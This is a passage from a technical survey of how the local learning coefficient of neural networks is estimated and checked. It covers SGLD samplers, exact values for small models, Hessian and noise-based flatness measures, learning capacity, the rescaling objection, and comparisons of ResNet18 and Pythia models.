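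Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSPropSGLD to AdamSGLD because its failures are easier to notice. When the step size is too large, its loss trace shows big spikes, and its estimates exceed d/2, the highest possible value, by orders of magnitude. AdamSGLD gets worse gradually, with no obvious sign in its loss traces. They also tried RMSPropSGLD on an attention head of a four-layer transformer trained on text, where it gave more consistent estimates than SGLD and was stable over a wider range of step sizes. The true value for that head is unknown, so this experiment tests only stability, not accuracy.

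### Upper bounds for networks with one hidden layer

Outside linear networks, mathematicians have worked out exact coefficients for particular model families, including some mixture models, restricted Boltzmann machines and certain networks with one hidden layer. Kurumadani gives upper bounds for a broader class of networks with one hidden layer. These bounds require that the activation function be analytic and zero at zero, and that the model be able to reproduce the true distribution. They cover swish, a smooth relative of ReLU, but they cover polynomial activations only if the true network has no hidden units.

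Kurumadani explains the bound as a shopping problem. Suppose the network has N inputs, M outputs and H hidden units, of which H* are needed to represent the true function. The budget is the number of incoming weights on the spare units, N(H − H*). The shopper can buy at most M(H − H*) items, the number of outgoing weights on those units. The prices are the orders of the activation function's nonzero derivatives at zero, and at price p the shop stocks M items for each distinct product of p inputs. The shopper buys the cheapest items first and may buy a fraction of an item. The bound on 2λ is the number of items bought plus (M + N)H*, the number of weights attached to the H* needed units.

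Watanabe's network with two tanh units and a true function of zero has one input and one output. The budget is 2 and the cap is 2. Tanh has nonzero derivatives of order 1, 3, 5 and so on. Each order gives one item, which uses an amount of the budget equal to its order. The first item uses 1, and the remaining 1 covers a third of the second item, for a total of 4/3 items. The bound on λ is half of this, or 2/3, which equals the value Watanabe found by resolving the singularity. With 100 tanh units, the budget of 100 covers ten items, since the first ten odd numbers add up to 100. The bound is then 5, in a network with 200 weights.

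With a single input, the bound agrees with the known coefficients in previously studied cases. With more inputs, it can be too high. One example is a network with one hidden layer, made of two 2×2 matrices with the activation σ(x) = x. When the true map is zero, the bound on λ is 2, but the true LLC with both matrices at zero is 3/2.

For someone checking a sampler, an upper bound can expose an overestimate but not an underestimate.

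### Exact values for models with two weights

*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds the exact LLC for any polynomial loss with two weights. It first plots each term as a point whose coordinates are the term's two exponents. The Newton polygon is the smallest convex region that contains these points and everything above and to the right of them. If the polynomial meets a further condition, the LLC is 1/δ, where (δ, δ) is the point at which the diagonal from the origin enters the region. The loss w₁²w₂⁴ has the single point (2, 4), so the diagonal enters at (4, 4) and the LLC is 1/4, as expected.

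The loss (w₁ + w₂)² breaks the condition. It depends on only one combination of the weights, so its LLC is 1/2, but the polygon gives 1 because the loss's points lie on the line from (2, 0) to (0, 2), which the diagonal crosses at (1, 1). Replacing w₂ by w₂ − w₁ turns the loss into w₂², and the polygon then gives 1/2. Earlier methods also used such substitutions, but for some polynomials they never stopped. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues prove a limit on how many substitutions are needed and show how to read off the LLC when the polygon still fails the condition afterward.

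They used the algorithm to check SGLD on small nonlinear networks. Each network applies the same 2×2 matrix in every layer, with entries that depend on only two weights, and raises the hidden values to a fixed power between layers. The true function is zero. Its loss is not always a polynomial, but a polynomial that stays within constant factors of it has the same LLC. The SGLD runs used the devinterp library with five chains, 10,000 steps, a step size of 10⁻⁵ and γ = 1. When the activation squares its input, the results are:

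| Layers | True LLC | SGLD estimate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 3/28 ≈ 0.107 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 1/20 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 3/124 ≈ 0.024 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

SGLD underestimated the LLC in every case where it returned a number, including those with cubes and fourth powers. It failed numerically on some of the largest networks. The exact calculation took under four minutes for each network in the table, while SGLD took seven to ten minutes on different hardware. The exact calculation did not finish within an hour for the largest networks.

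Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues caution that they used one fixed choice of settings. Short runs probably explain much of the error. In 10,000 steps of this size, noise alone moves a weight only about 0.3 from its starting point. With five layers, the lowest-order terms of the loss have degree 62. Ignoring constant factors, a leading term such as (θ₁ + θ₂)⁶², where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two weights, stays below 0.0001 until the sum reaches about 0.86. The loss is therefore practically zero for most of the run. Longer runs or larger steps might give much better estimates, but the paper includes no test of this.

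These networks also show the limits of relying on the order of the estimates. The estimates in the table correctly fall with depth, but by a factor of about 110, while the true value falls by a factor of 31. With two layers, the estimates rank two activations in the wrong order. The true LLC is 0.1875 for cubes and 0.15 for fourth powers, but SGLD gives 0.081 and 0.093. All these runs used the same settings, so keeping the settings fixed does not guarantee a correct comparison.

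The exact method could also check estimates for a large network in which all but two weights are frozen, if a suitable polynomial is available. It does not extend readily to more than two free weights. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues know of no algorithm for the general case that avoids a full resolution of singularities.

### Deep nonlinear networks

The exact LLC is not known for any deep nonlinear network of practical size. Furman and Lau say the estimator's accuracy on such networks will remain an open question until there is substantial new mathematics. Its accuracy on image classifiers and language models is therefore inferred, mainly from results on deep linear networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland warn that linear networks may not capture every form of degeneracy. For instance, when a ReLU unit never activates on the data, its outgoing weights can change freely without affecting the network's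 outputs on that data, and so can its incoming weights until a change activates the unit. Linear networks have no such boundary. Lau and colleagues accordingly describe their ResNet18 estimates as uncalibrated and rely on comparisons between networks that share an architecture, a dataset and sampling settings.

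## Other measurements of flatness and volume

Sampling is one of several ways to describe the basin around a trained network. Most of the alternatives are older, and many need less computation. They can disagree with an LLC estimate without either being wrong, because they often measure different properties of the same basin. As before, calculations without a named source are direct arithmetic.

### Trace, determinant and rank of the Hessian

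The Hessian of a network with a million weights has 10¹² entries, which is too many to work with directly. But software can multiply the Hessian by a vector without storing the matrix, using only a few times as much compute as a gradient. These products are enough to estimate the trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues, because zᵀHz averages to the trace when every entry of the vector z is +1 or −1 at random. One direction with curvature 1,000 has the same trace as a thousand directions with curvature 1. But each of these directions adds 1/2 to the LLC whatever its curvature, so the LLCs are 1/2 and 500.

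The determinant needs every eigenvalue, so it takes far more computation. Lau and colleagues note that Zhang and colleagues (2018) and Smith and Le (2018) used the determinant's logarithm to compare the free energy of minima. At a degenerate minimum, this logarithm mostly reflects rounding error. If an eigenvalue that should be zero comes out as 10⁻¹⁴ instead of 10⁻¹², half its logarithm changes by 2.3, and a million such eigenvalues change the total by 2.3 million.

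The rank r avoids this problem. It gives the bounds on the LLC mentioned earlier:

r/2 ≤ λ ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/4.

For the lower bound, a smooth change of coordinates turns the excess loss near w* into the sum of r squared coordinates and a nonnegative function of the other coordinates. If the excess loss is below ε, each of those r coordinates is within √ε of zero, so the volume shrinks at least as fast as ε^(r/2).

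The upper bound comes from a box around w* that extends √ε along each curved direction and ε^(1/4) along each flat one. In this box, the quadratic terms of the loss, the fourth-order terms in the flat directions, and the terms that combine one curved displacement with two flat ones are all at most of order ε. The loss has no cubic term in the flat directions alone, which could be larger, because w* is a minimum. The excess loss is therefore at most of order ε throughout the box, and the box's volume is proportional to ε^(r/2 + (d − r)/4).

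For w₁²w₂⁴ at the origin, every second derivative is zero, so the Hessian's rank bounds the LLC between 0 and 1/2. The true LLC is 1/4, but the Hessian can't determine it, because a constant loss and w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ have the same Hessian at the origin and LLCs of 0 and 1/2 respectively. Higher derivatives tighten the bounds slightly. The lowest term of w₁²w₂⁴ is of sixth order, so a square with sides of length ε^(1/6) has an excess loss of order ε, which lowers the upper bound to 1/3. In a network with a million weights and a Hessian of rank 10,000, the rank bounds are 5,000 and 252,500.

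Computed eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so the measured rank of the Hessian also depends on a cut-off. The LLC estimate has a soft cut-off too, at a curvature of γ/(nβ). In a purely quadratic basin, a fully equilibrated estimate is roughly half the number of eigenvalues above this cut-off, so sampling provides little information beyond the count. The estimate and the count differ where the loss is not quadratic.

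### Adding noise to the weights

PAC-Bayes theory bounds the test error of a predictor whose weights are drawn from a distribution. The bound combines the average training error with a penalty for how far the distribution departs from a prior. A broad distribution usually has a lower penalty, so a network that tolerates a lot of noise in its weights gets a better bound. This suggests measuring flatness by adding independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² to every weight and recording the average rise in loss. Near a minimum, the rise is about ½σ² tr(H), where H is the Hessian of the loss, because uᵀHu averages σ² tr(H) for such noise u.

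The LLC estimate is also an average rise in loss under random displacements, multiplied by nβ, but Lau and colleagues explain that the distribution of these displacements depends on the loss. Suppose the loss has curvature 100 in one direction and 1 in another. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01 raises the loss by an average of 0.005 in the first direction and 0.00005 in the second, so the steep direction accounts for 99 percent of the result. Samples from the tempered local posterior spread ten times further in the shallow direction than in the steep one, so each direction contributes about 1/2 to the LLC estimate.

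| Excess loss | Trace of the Hessian | Rank bounds on λ | Average rise under Gaussian noise | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 4 | 1 to 1 | 2σ² | 1 |
| w₁² | 2 | 1/2 to 3/4 | σ² | 1/2 |
| 100w₁² | 200 | 1/2 to 3/4 | 100σ² | 1/2 |
| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | 0 | 0 to 1/2 | 6σ⁴ | 1/2 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 0 | 0 to 1/2 | 3σ⁶ | 1/4 |
| w₁⁶ | 0 | 0 to 1/2 | 15σ⁶ | 1/6 |

Varying σ does not recover the LLC either. The last two losses both rise as σ⁶, but their LLCs differ. The minima of w₁²w₂⁴ form a cross, and samples can spread out along its arms, while Gaussian noise is not concentrated there.

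The noise test needs only evaluations of the loss at independent draws, with no gradients or burn-in. An LLC estimate with too strong a pull is no more informative than this test because, as noted earlier, it measures total curvature and is roughly nβ times the result of a noise test with variance 1/γ.

### The learning capacity

A different approach infers complexity from how quickly the test loss falls as the training set grows. LaMont and Wiggins defined the learning capacity in *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (2017) by analogy with heat capacity in physics:

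C(N) = −N² dU/dN,

where U(N) is the expected test loss after learning from N examples. For Bayesian predictions, singular learning theory gives a test loss of about U₀ + λ/N at large N, where U₀ is a constant and λ is the global learning coefficient. Differentiating gives C = λ. At smaller N, the learning capacity is a finite-data relative of the coefficient.

In *Learning Capacity*, Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023) measured learning capacity by training networks on about 15 amounts of data. For each amount they trained 100 networks, using four resampled datasets, five ways of splitting each into training and test data, and five random initialisations. They then fitted a smooth curve to the test losses and took its derivative. One curve therefore takes around 1,500 training runs, but the method doesn't need access to the weights, so it also works for random forests and nearest-neighbour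 classifiers.

The measured capacities were small fractions of the number of weights. A network with one hidden layer that classified handwritten digits as even or odd had a capacity of 609 ± 560, or 0.8 percent of its 78,902 weights. An image classifier with 298,542 weights had a capacity of 5,805 ± 1,145, or 1.9 percent, and a recurrent language model with 14 million weights had a capacity of 14,762 ± 2,345, or 0.1 percent. The uncertainty is large because taking a derivative magnifies errors. Without smoothing, an error of 0.001 in the drop in test loss between 40,000 and 50,000 examples shifts the capacity by 200.

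In many of the networks, the capacity C levelled off at both small and large N. For one image classifier and the language model above, it had not levelled off at the largest N, so their values may be far from any limit. If the test loss fell as N^(−1/2), for instance, C would keep growing as √N.

Even at large N, the capacity may differ from the learning coefficient, because the experiments averaged the losses of individually trained networks, while the theory concerns predictions averaged over the posterior. Chen and colleagues also tried SGLD on a growing dataset and got much larger capacities. They attribute the larger values to noise in the loss curve, and suspect that SGLD samples from a broader distribution than ordinary training reaches.

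The capacity had the same order of magnitude as an effective dimension from PAC-Bayes theory, which is the number of Hessian eigenvalues above a cut-off that falls roughly as 1/N. The rank correlation between the two was 0.99 for the digit network. For a small convolutional network it was only 0.2 and not statistically significant.

The learning capacity describes an architecture, a dataset and a training method together, so it cannot distinguish between two checkpoints of the same run. This is its main difference from the LLC for work on trained networks.

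### Measuring the volume directly

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the volume of a basin instead of its exponent. From the trained weights they move in a random direction u until the change in the network's behaviour reaches a set threshold, and record the distance r(u). In d dimensions, the volume is proportional to the average of r(u)^d. The method counts only points that a straight line from the trained weights can reach without crossing the threshold.

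They measure the change in behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new outputs instead of the loss. This divergence is zero at the starting weights and never negative, so the method also works at checkpoints that are not minima of the loss. They also weight the volume by the Gaussian distribution used to initialise the network, which keeps the volume finite when some directions in weight space have no effect and makes it the probability of drawing such a network at random.

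For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate this probability at about 1 in 10^(3.6×10⁸), with a threshold of 0.01 nats. That is about 39 bits for each of roughly 31 million weights, more than it takes to store a weight as a 32-bit number. Either the true probability is much higher, or many trained weights lie far outside the range typical at initialisation.

The estimate is likely to be too low because rare directions dominate the average of r(u)^d. Suppose an ellipsoid in a million dimensions has radius 1 along half of its axes and 0.1 along the rest. Its radius is close to 0.14 in almost every random direction, but a ball of the same volume has a radius of 0.32. When both radii are raised to the millionth power, the results differ by about 350,000 orders of magnitude. The estimator is unbiased in theory, but in any feasible run it almost always gives far too small a volume.

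Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by choosing flatter directions more often and correcting for this choice. They find these directions from the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimiser keeps during training. An unbiased estimate of a positive quantity is rarely much too high, so they treat larger results as more accurate. They use 100 random directions for most results and evaluate Pythia on only 20 text sequences. This takes much less computation than a long SGLD run, but they say they don't know how close their results are to the true volumes.

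The slope of log volume against log threshold should be comparable to an LLC. For Pythia, the slope was about d/2, which is the value for a regular model and much higher than typical LLC estimates. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that this may be because the KL divergence is less degenerate than the training loss, or because the Gaussian weighting hides flat directions.

The estimator could also produce a slope of d/2 itself. Suppose that, out of a million directions, half are flat and the rest have equal curvature. At small thresholds, the true slope is 250,000, because only the curved directions contribute. But almost every random direction mixes both kinds, so its radius grows as the square root of the threshold, and the estimated slope is 500,000. A measured slope of d/2 is therefore weak evidence that a network has few flat directions.

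As a check, Scherlis and Belrose propose a slower alternative, which runs SGLD at many temperatures and combines the results by thermodynamic integration. An LLC estimate gives the slope at one scale, and adding up slopes over many scales gives a volume. *Perspective* (2017), a review of energy landscapes for machine learning, describes a similar method from physics. In that method, a basin contains all points from which energy minimisation leads to the same minimum, so checking whether a step has left the basin takes a full minimisation. When a loss threshold defines the basin, the check takes only one evaluation of the loss.

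### The rescaling objection

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) raises a more basic objection to measures of flatness. Because ReLU networks have a rescaling symmetry, dividing one layer by a positive number α and multiplying the next by α doesn't affect performance on new data, but it can change the curvature by any factor.

Networks that compute the same function can differ greatly in their Hessian trace and their sensitivity to weight noise. One example is the two-weight network a·ReLU(bx), where the inputs are positive with a mean square of 1 and the correct output is x. For b > 0, half the mean squared error is ½(ab − 1)², which is zero whenever ab = 1. The Hessian at such a point has trace a² + b², which is 2 at a = b = 1 but about a million at a = 1,000 and b = 0.001. Adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.0001 to the weights raises the loss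 on average by about 10⁻⁸ at the first point and about 0.005 at the second.

Volume also fails, because it can be infinite. The weights with loss below ε form a strip around the curve ab = 1. Its width at each a is proportional to √ε/a, and adding up these widths over all large a gives an infinite area. Dinh and colleagues prove that the connected low-loss region has infinite volume at every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, provided neither weight matrix is zero. By this measure, all such minima are equally flat. Even after correcting for the scale of whole layers, rescaling individual neurons can still change the metrics, according to *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021).

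The rank of the Hessian survives, because rescaling multiplies the Hessian on both sides by an invertible matrix. So does the LLC. Lau and colleagues prove this for any change of coordinates that is smooth and has a smooth inverse. Such a map stretches volumes by a factor that varies from point to point, but in a small neighbourhood this factor stays between two positive constants c₁ and c₂. If V(ε) is the low-loss volume in the old coordinates and Ṽ(ε) the volume in the new ones, then

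c₁V(ε) ≤ Ṽ(ε) ≤ c₂V(ε).

Constant factors cannot change the exponent as ε goes to zero, so λ and the multiplicity stay the same, although the volume at any fixed ε can change. In the example, the LLC is 1/2 everywhere on the curve ab = 1.

The LLC can change if the map's inverse is not smooth. For example, setting w = v³ turns the loss w² into v⁶ and lowers the LLC from 1/2 to 1/6. This map is smooth and one-to-one, but its derivative is zero at v = 0, so it shrinks volumes near zero by arbitrarily large factors and no positive c₁ exists.

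### What the rescaling experiment tested

The proof concerns the true LLC, and an estimate need not share its invariance. In the earlier experiment, step sizes set by hand kept the estimates constant over eight orders of magnitude of α. Dividing the first layer by α multiplies the loss's curvature in that layer's weights by α², and multiplying the second layer by α divides the curvature there by α². To cancel these changes, the step sizes need factors of 1/α² for the first layer and α² for the second. Both Lau and colleagues and Furman and Lau print these factors the other way round, presumably by mistake, since that would make the mismatch worse.

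If we scale the step sizes by the right factors and ignore the pull towards w*, the rescaled chain is the original chain in different units. The same random numbers produce the same functions and losses at every step, so the estimate cannot depend on α. The experiment is a useful check that the implementation preserves the symmetry, but it isn't evidence that a sampler can handle badly scaled layers, because the chosen step sizes remove that difficulty.

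With α = 100, the loss curves 10,000 times more sharply in the first layer's weights, so ordinary SGLD may need steps 10,000 times smaller for all weights. The loss also curves 10,000 times less sharply in the second layer's weights, so the chain could need 10⁸ times as many steps to equilibrate in them. RMSPropSGLD would reduce this factor to about 10,000. Furman and Lau say that a practical preconditioner must be learned adaptively, but their experiment does not test one.

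The pull toward w* breaks the symmetry even with exact sampling, because rescaling changes distances from w*. If a direction in the second layer has curvature 0.1 and α = 1,000, rescaling reduces its curvature to 10⁻⁷. With nβ = 72,000 and γ = 1, its contribution to the estimate falls from 0.500 to 0.004.

Much smaller changes of scale can also affect the LLC estimate when chains are short. ResNet18 uses batch normalisation, which standardises the signals between layers. Doubling the weights that feed into a batch normalisation layer leaves the function practically unchanged but divides the curvature in those weights by four. With the sampling settings of the main ResNet18 experiments, a direction whose curvature falls from 0.4 to 0.1 contributes 0.121 to the estimate instead of 0.335. Two classifiers that compute the same function can therefore have different LLC estimates because one has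 larger weights.

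## Comparing trained networks, and what a lower estimate means

The size of the weights alone can make two networks' LLC estimates differ, even when there is no real difference between the networks. Researchers still use the estimates mainly for comparison, because they cannot check the absolute values for image classifiers or language models. Calculations without a named source are direct arithmetic.

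### Conditions for a fair comparison

A fair comparison requires the same loss, data, nβ, γ, step size, batch size and chain length for both networks. Even then, only the relative values of the estimates are very informative.

Estimates from different papers rarely meet these conditions. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) sampled language models with γ = 300 and nβ = 30, so the pull towards w* suppresses directions with curvature below about 10. In the main ResNet18 experiments of Lau and colleagues, this cut-off is 0.0002, although short chains effectively raise it to about 0.4. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) uses γ = 10,000 and credits its settings to Lau and colleagues, who advise a γ of 1 to 10 for troublesome chains. Its estimates varied by less than 5 percent between repeated runs. But with its step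 size of 10⁻⁵, the pull alone draws the chain back towards w* within about 20 steps, so the runs might agree regardless of the shape of the loss.

Using the same settings for both networks can still give a misleading comparison if the networks differ in curvature. Suppose one network has 2,000 directions with curvature 1, another has 6,000 with curvature 0.1, and all their other directions are flat. The true LLCs are 1,000 and 3,000. With the settings of the main ResNet18 experiments, the chains end after 3,000 steps with estimates of about 940 and 730, so the network with the higher LLC gets the lower estimate. Tuning the sampler separately for each network does not fix this, because the two estimates would then describe the loss at different scales.

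It is better to look for one setting that works for every network in the comparison. *Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026) does this for checkpoints from before and after grokking, a delayed jump in test accuracy. For each task, it tries 25 combinations of step size and γ, judges each by the checkpoint where its estimates are less repeatable, and picks the most repeatable one. The chains must also agree at both checkpoints. Short chains can agree on a value that is too low, so the paper includes a run with nine times as much computation. In that run, the ratio between the estimates before and after grokking stayed the same, within the variation between seeds.

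Bad settings are harder to notice with plain SGLD than with RMSPropSGLD. Hitchcock and Hoogland warn that plain SGLD may return plausible but inaccurate estimates where RMSPropSGLD would fail numerically.

### Image classifiers trained in different ways

Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. They varied one training setting at a time and repeated every configuration with five random seeds:

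| Setting varied | Range | Fixed settings | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.005 to 0.2 | Batch size 512, no momentum | 30,000 |
| Batch size | 16 to 1,024 | Learning rate 0.01, no momentum | 100,000 |
| Momentum | 0 to 0.9 | Learning rate 0.05, batch size 512 | 20,000 |
| L2 penalty α | 0 to 0.1 | Learning rate 0.0005, batch size 512, momentum 0.9 | 15,000 |
| L2 penalty α | 0 to 0.1 | Learning rate 0.001, batch size 512, no momentum | 50,000 |

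Networks trained with higher learning rates, smaller batches or higher momentum had lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy. The training loss reached zero in most runs, so it could not distinguish them. Repeating the learning-rate and batch-size experiments with a momentum of 0.9 gave much the same pattern. Estimates were also lower with stronger L2 penalties. The paper presents these results as curves with 95 percent confidence intervals, without numerical values.

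Lau and colleagues interpret the pattern as implicit regularization, a tendency of the optimiser itself to favour simpler networks. The first three experiments are not fully independent evidence for this, because all three settings control how much SGD fluctuates. Around a quadratic minimum, the variance of the weights is roughly proportional to

learning rate / (batch size × (1 − momentum)).

The experiments vary this quantity by factors of 40, 64 and 10. The batch-size runs also differ in the number of passes through the training set. Over 100,000 steps, a network trained with batches of 16 made 32 passes, and one trained with batches of 1,024 made 2,048.

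Batch normalisation offers a less interesting explanation. The loss does not change when the weights feeding a batch normalisation layer all grow by the same factor, so the gradient is perpendicular to that weight vector. A step of plain SGD with learning rate η and gradient g therefore always lengthens the vector:

‖w − ηg‖² = ‖w‖² + η²‖g‖².

Larger steps and noisier gradients tend to make the weight norm grow faster. A larger norm lowers the estimates from short chains, so the estimates could fall at high learning rates and small batch sizes even if the true LLC stayed the same.

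The L2 results count against this explanation. An L2 penalty shortens the weights and increases the curvature, which should raise the estimates, but they fell. Part of that fall may be an artefact of sampling without the penalty. Running much longer chains on a few of the networks, or rescaling their weights to equal length before sampling, would help separate these possibilities.

### Differences between training runs

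A comparison also needs to show that the gap between two groups of networks is larger than the variation within each group. Lau and colleagues tested this on MNIST's 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, using a ReLU network with two hidden layers and 1,863,690 weights. They trained it 80 times with ordinary SGD and 80 times with entropy-SGD, using the same data and 200 epochs each time.

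Entropy-SGD is designed to minimise the local free energy instead of the loss. The gradient of the free energy with respect to w*, the centre of the Gaussian pull, is γ(w* − E[w]), where E[w] is the average of weights sampled around w*. Descending this gradient moves the network towards the middle of the nearby low-loss weights. Lau and colleagues used five samples per step to approximate the average. They expected entropy-SGD to find minima with lower LLC estimates, because a lower LLC reduces the free energy.

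The estimates confirmed this, and they varied very little between runs with the same optimiser. All were on the order of 1,000, which, if accurate, means about 2,000 effective parameters, or 0.1 percent of the weights. The true LLC could be much higher, because with these sampling settings the estimate largely misses directions with curvature below about 0.03.

The experiment is a good check that the estimator responds in the expected direction. It is weaker evidence that entropy-SGD finds more degenerate minima, because the free energy also depends on curvature. An optimiser that found flatter but no more degenerate minima would also lower both the free energy and an estimate from short chains.

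In the same paper, Lau and colleagues tested whether LLC estimates are repeatable for language models. They trained a transformer ten times on about 5 billion tokens from the Pile, a large text collection. The network had two layers of attention, 3,355,016 weights and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens. At the end of training, the ten estimates were small compared with the number of weights. They were also close together, perhaps partly because of the strong pull. The experiment had no second group of models, so it does not test whether the estimate can detect a difference between language models.

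### Compressing language models

If a low LLC means that many nearby weights work almost as well, a network with a low LLC should still work when its weights are stored less precisely. Urdshals and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same text in the same order. They used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at checkpoints between 2,000 and 90,000 training steps.

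Their theory uses minimum description length, the length of the shortest message that lets a receiver who knows the model's architecture recover the data. The sender first transmits approximate weights, then the data in a code based on the model's predictions. With n examples, an excess loss of about 1/n per example lengthens the message by only a constant in total, so there is no point in describing the weights more precisely. Describing them to that precision adds λ log n to the message length, to leading order, which is the same term as in the free energy. The theorem assumes that the model can reproduce the data distribution, and its λ is the global coefficient.

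Quantization, which rounds every weight to a value on a grid, does not use such an efficient code. Urdshals and colleagues connect it to the LLC with a less formal argument. They require the volume of a grid cell to be no larger than the volume of the low-loss set. With d weights and a tolerance ε, this gives a budget of about

(λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

bits per weight. A cell with the right volume may still have the wrong shape, though. For the loss w₁² with w₂ free and ε = 0.0001, the formula allows a grid spacing of 0.1. Rounding can then move w₁ by 0.05 and raise the loss by 0.0025, which is 25 times the tolerance. An equally spaced grid must be fine enough for the steepest direction, so it cannot take full advantage of the flat ones.

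The experiments limited every weight to a range from −M to M and rounded it to the nearest of n_q − 1 equally spaced values, with M chosen to minimise the loss after rounding. The measure of compressibility was the smallest n_q that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. This critical n_q increased with the LLC estimate over training, so checkpoints with higher estimates needed finer grids. Straight-line fits had an R² of at least 0.98 in every model, but only over selected ranges of checkpoints. Other limits on the rise in loss gave similar curves.

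The relationship was less regular for other kinds of compression:

| Change to the weights | Relationship with the LLC estimate |
|---|---|
| Rounding, with M chosen to minimise the loss | Critical n_q rises, nearly linearly over selected checkpoints |
| Rounding, with M set to the largest weight | Critical n_q rises, but straight lines fit less well |
| Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones | Less compressible at higher estimates, except that the 6.9-billion-weight model levels off late in training |
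| Noise proportional to each weight | Mostly less tolerance at higher estimates |
| Noise of equal size on every weight | No simple pattern |
| Removing random attention heads, then retraining | Loss curves too irregular to compare |

Urdshals and colleagues excluded checkpoints after step 90,000 because training appeared unstable. At step 90,000, their main quantization method failed for the models with 14 million and 70 million weights.

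The paper presents the correlations as an independent check on LLC estimates in large transformers. The check is weaker than an R² of 0.98 suggests, because both quantities rise during training. The paper also plots the critical n_q against the training step, and the curves have a similar shape. Any other quantity that rises steadily over the same checkpoints might correlate equally well. Comparing several models at the same training step and loss would be more informative.

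The theory also predicts that log₂ n_q is linear in the LLC, while the fits use n_q itself, though both can look linear over a narrow range. The absolute values do not match either. For 6.9 billion weights, an estimate of 500 and a tolerance of 0.5, the formula gives about 7 × 10⁻⁸ bits per weight, whereas the coarsest grid in this scheme needs two.

Urdshals and colleagues call their own estimates unrealistic. The estimates are on the order of hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights. The step size falls from 10⁻³ for the smallest model to 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the largest, and models with at least a billion weights get 100 sampling steps instead of 200. The estimates are therefore comparable within one model's training run but not between model sizes. Computing time is another obstacle to better settings, since one estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on an H200 GPU.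 No comparison of LLC estimates between separately trained large models seems to have appeared in 2026.

### What theory promises about test error

In Bayesian learning, λ determines how well a model predicts new data. The prediction for the next example averages the model's predictions over the whole posterior. Its probability is Z_{n+1}/Z_n, where Z_n is the marginal likelihood of the first n examples, so its loss is F_{n+1} − F_n. Using the leading terms of the free energy, and writing L₀ for the lowest attainable loss, the average loss on the next example is about

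L₀ + λ log(n + 1) − λ log n ≈ L₀ + λ/n.

The expected excess loss is therefore λ/n for large n. Levine gives this formula for the global coefficient. The same argument applies to the LLC, for a posterior confined to a neighbourhood of w*, if the neighbourhood meets the theory's conditions. With 60,000 examples, a coefficient of 1,000 means an excess loss of about 0.017. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, a difference of 500 between two LLCs changes the predicted test loss by only 0.01.

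The posterior also favours the regions that rank best under this formula. If two regions fit the data equally well but have coefficients λ_A and λ_B, their free energies differ by (λ_A − λ_B) log n, so the odds in favour of B grow as n^(λ_A − λ_B). If B's coefficient is lower by 1, using a hundred times as much data multiplies those odds by a hundred.

The excess loss λ/n is for predictions averaged over the posterior, and it need not apply to a single trained network. Suppose the data again have mean 0 and variance 1. If the model's mean is its weight w, then λ = 1/2 and the Bayesian excess loss is about 1/(2n). If the model's mean is w³, then λ = 1/6 and the Bayesian excess loss is about 1/(6n), because a smooth prior on w now puts more probability on means near zero. But the single best fit sets the mean to the data average in both models, so its expected excess loss is 1/(2n) even when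 λ is lower.

According to *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026), theory has validated the global coefficient only in the Bayesian setting. Lau and colleagues likewise say it is unknown whether the coefficient's connection with generalization holds beyond that setting. Their ResNet18 networks with low estimates had higher test accuracy, which is consistent with such a connection, but λ/n does not predict that result.

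### From Bayesian learning to SGD

Applying the theory to ordinary training assumes that SGD behaves somewhat like Bayesian learning. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) says that treating points along an SGD run as local Bayesian models is a proposal, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) calls the link to stages in SGD training conjectural.

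Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, try to derive the connection. They model late training as diffusion through a porous material, where dead ends slow a particle down. In ordinary Brownian motion, the distance from the start grows as t^(1/2). In small networks they trained, the weights moved faster than this early in training and more slowly later. Their model gives the distance as t^(1/k), with

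k = 2λ/d_s.

Here the LLC λ acts as a fractal dimension of the set of good weights, and the spectral dimension d_s describes how quickly SGD reaches new parts of it. If k = 4, moving twice as far takes 16 times as long, compared with 4 times in Brownian motion.

Their model predicts that if SGD runs long enough to reach a steady state, the density of the weights is proportional to exp(−cL_n(w)/D), where c is a constant and D measures how fast the weights diffuse. This has the form of a Bayesian posterior at a different temperature. Within one region, SGD, like the posterior, would then favour degenerate weights because they occupy more volume. Hennick and De Baerdemacker report experiments that support this correspondence.

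The derivation requires large batches, a single diffusion rate for all directions, and an LLC that is roughly constant across the region. The last requirement limits its use for comparing networks, because two networks with different LLCs lie in different regions. Where SGD ends up depends on which regions it can reach, and Hennick and De Baerdemacker acknowledge that SGD therefore concentrates more heavily in some places than the posterior does.

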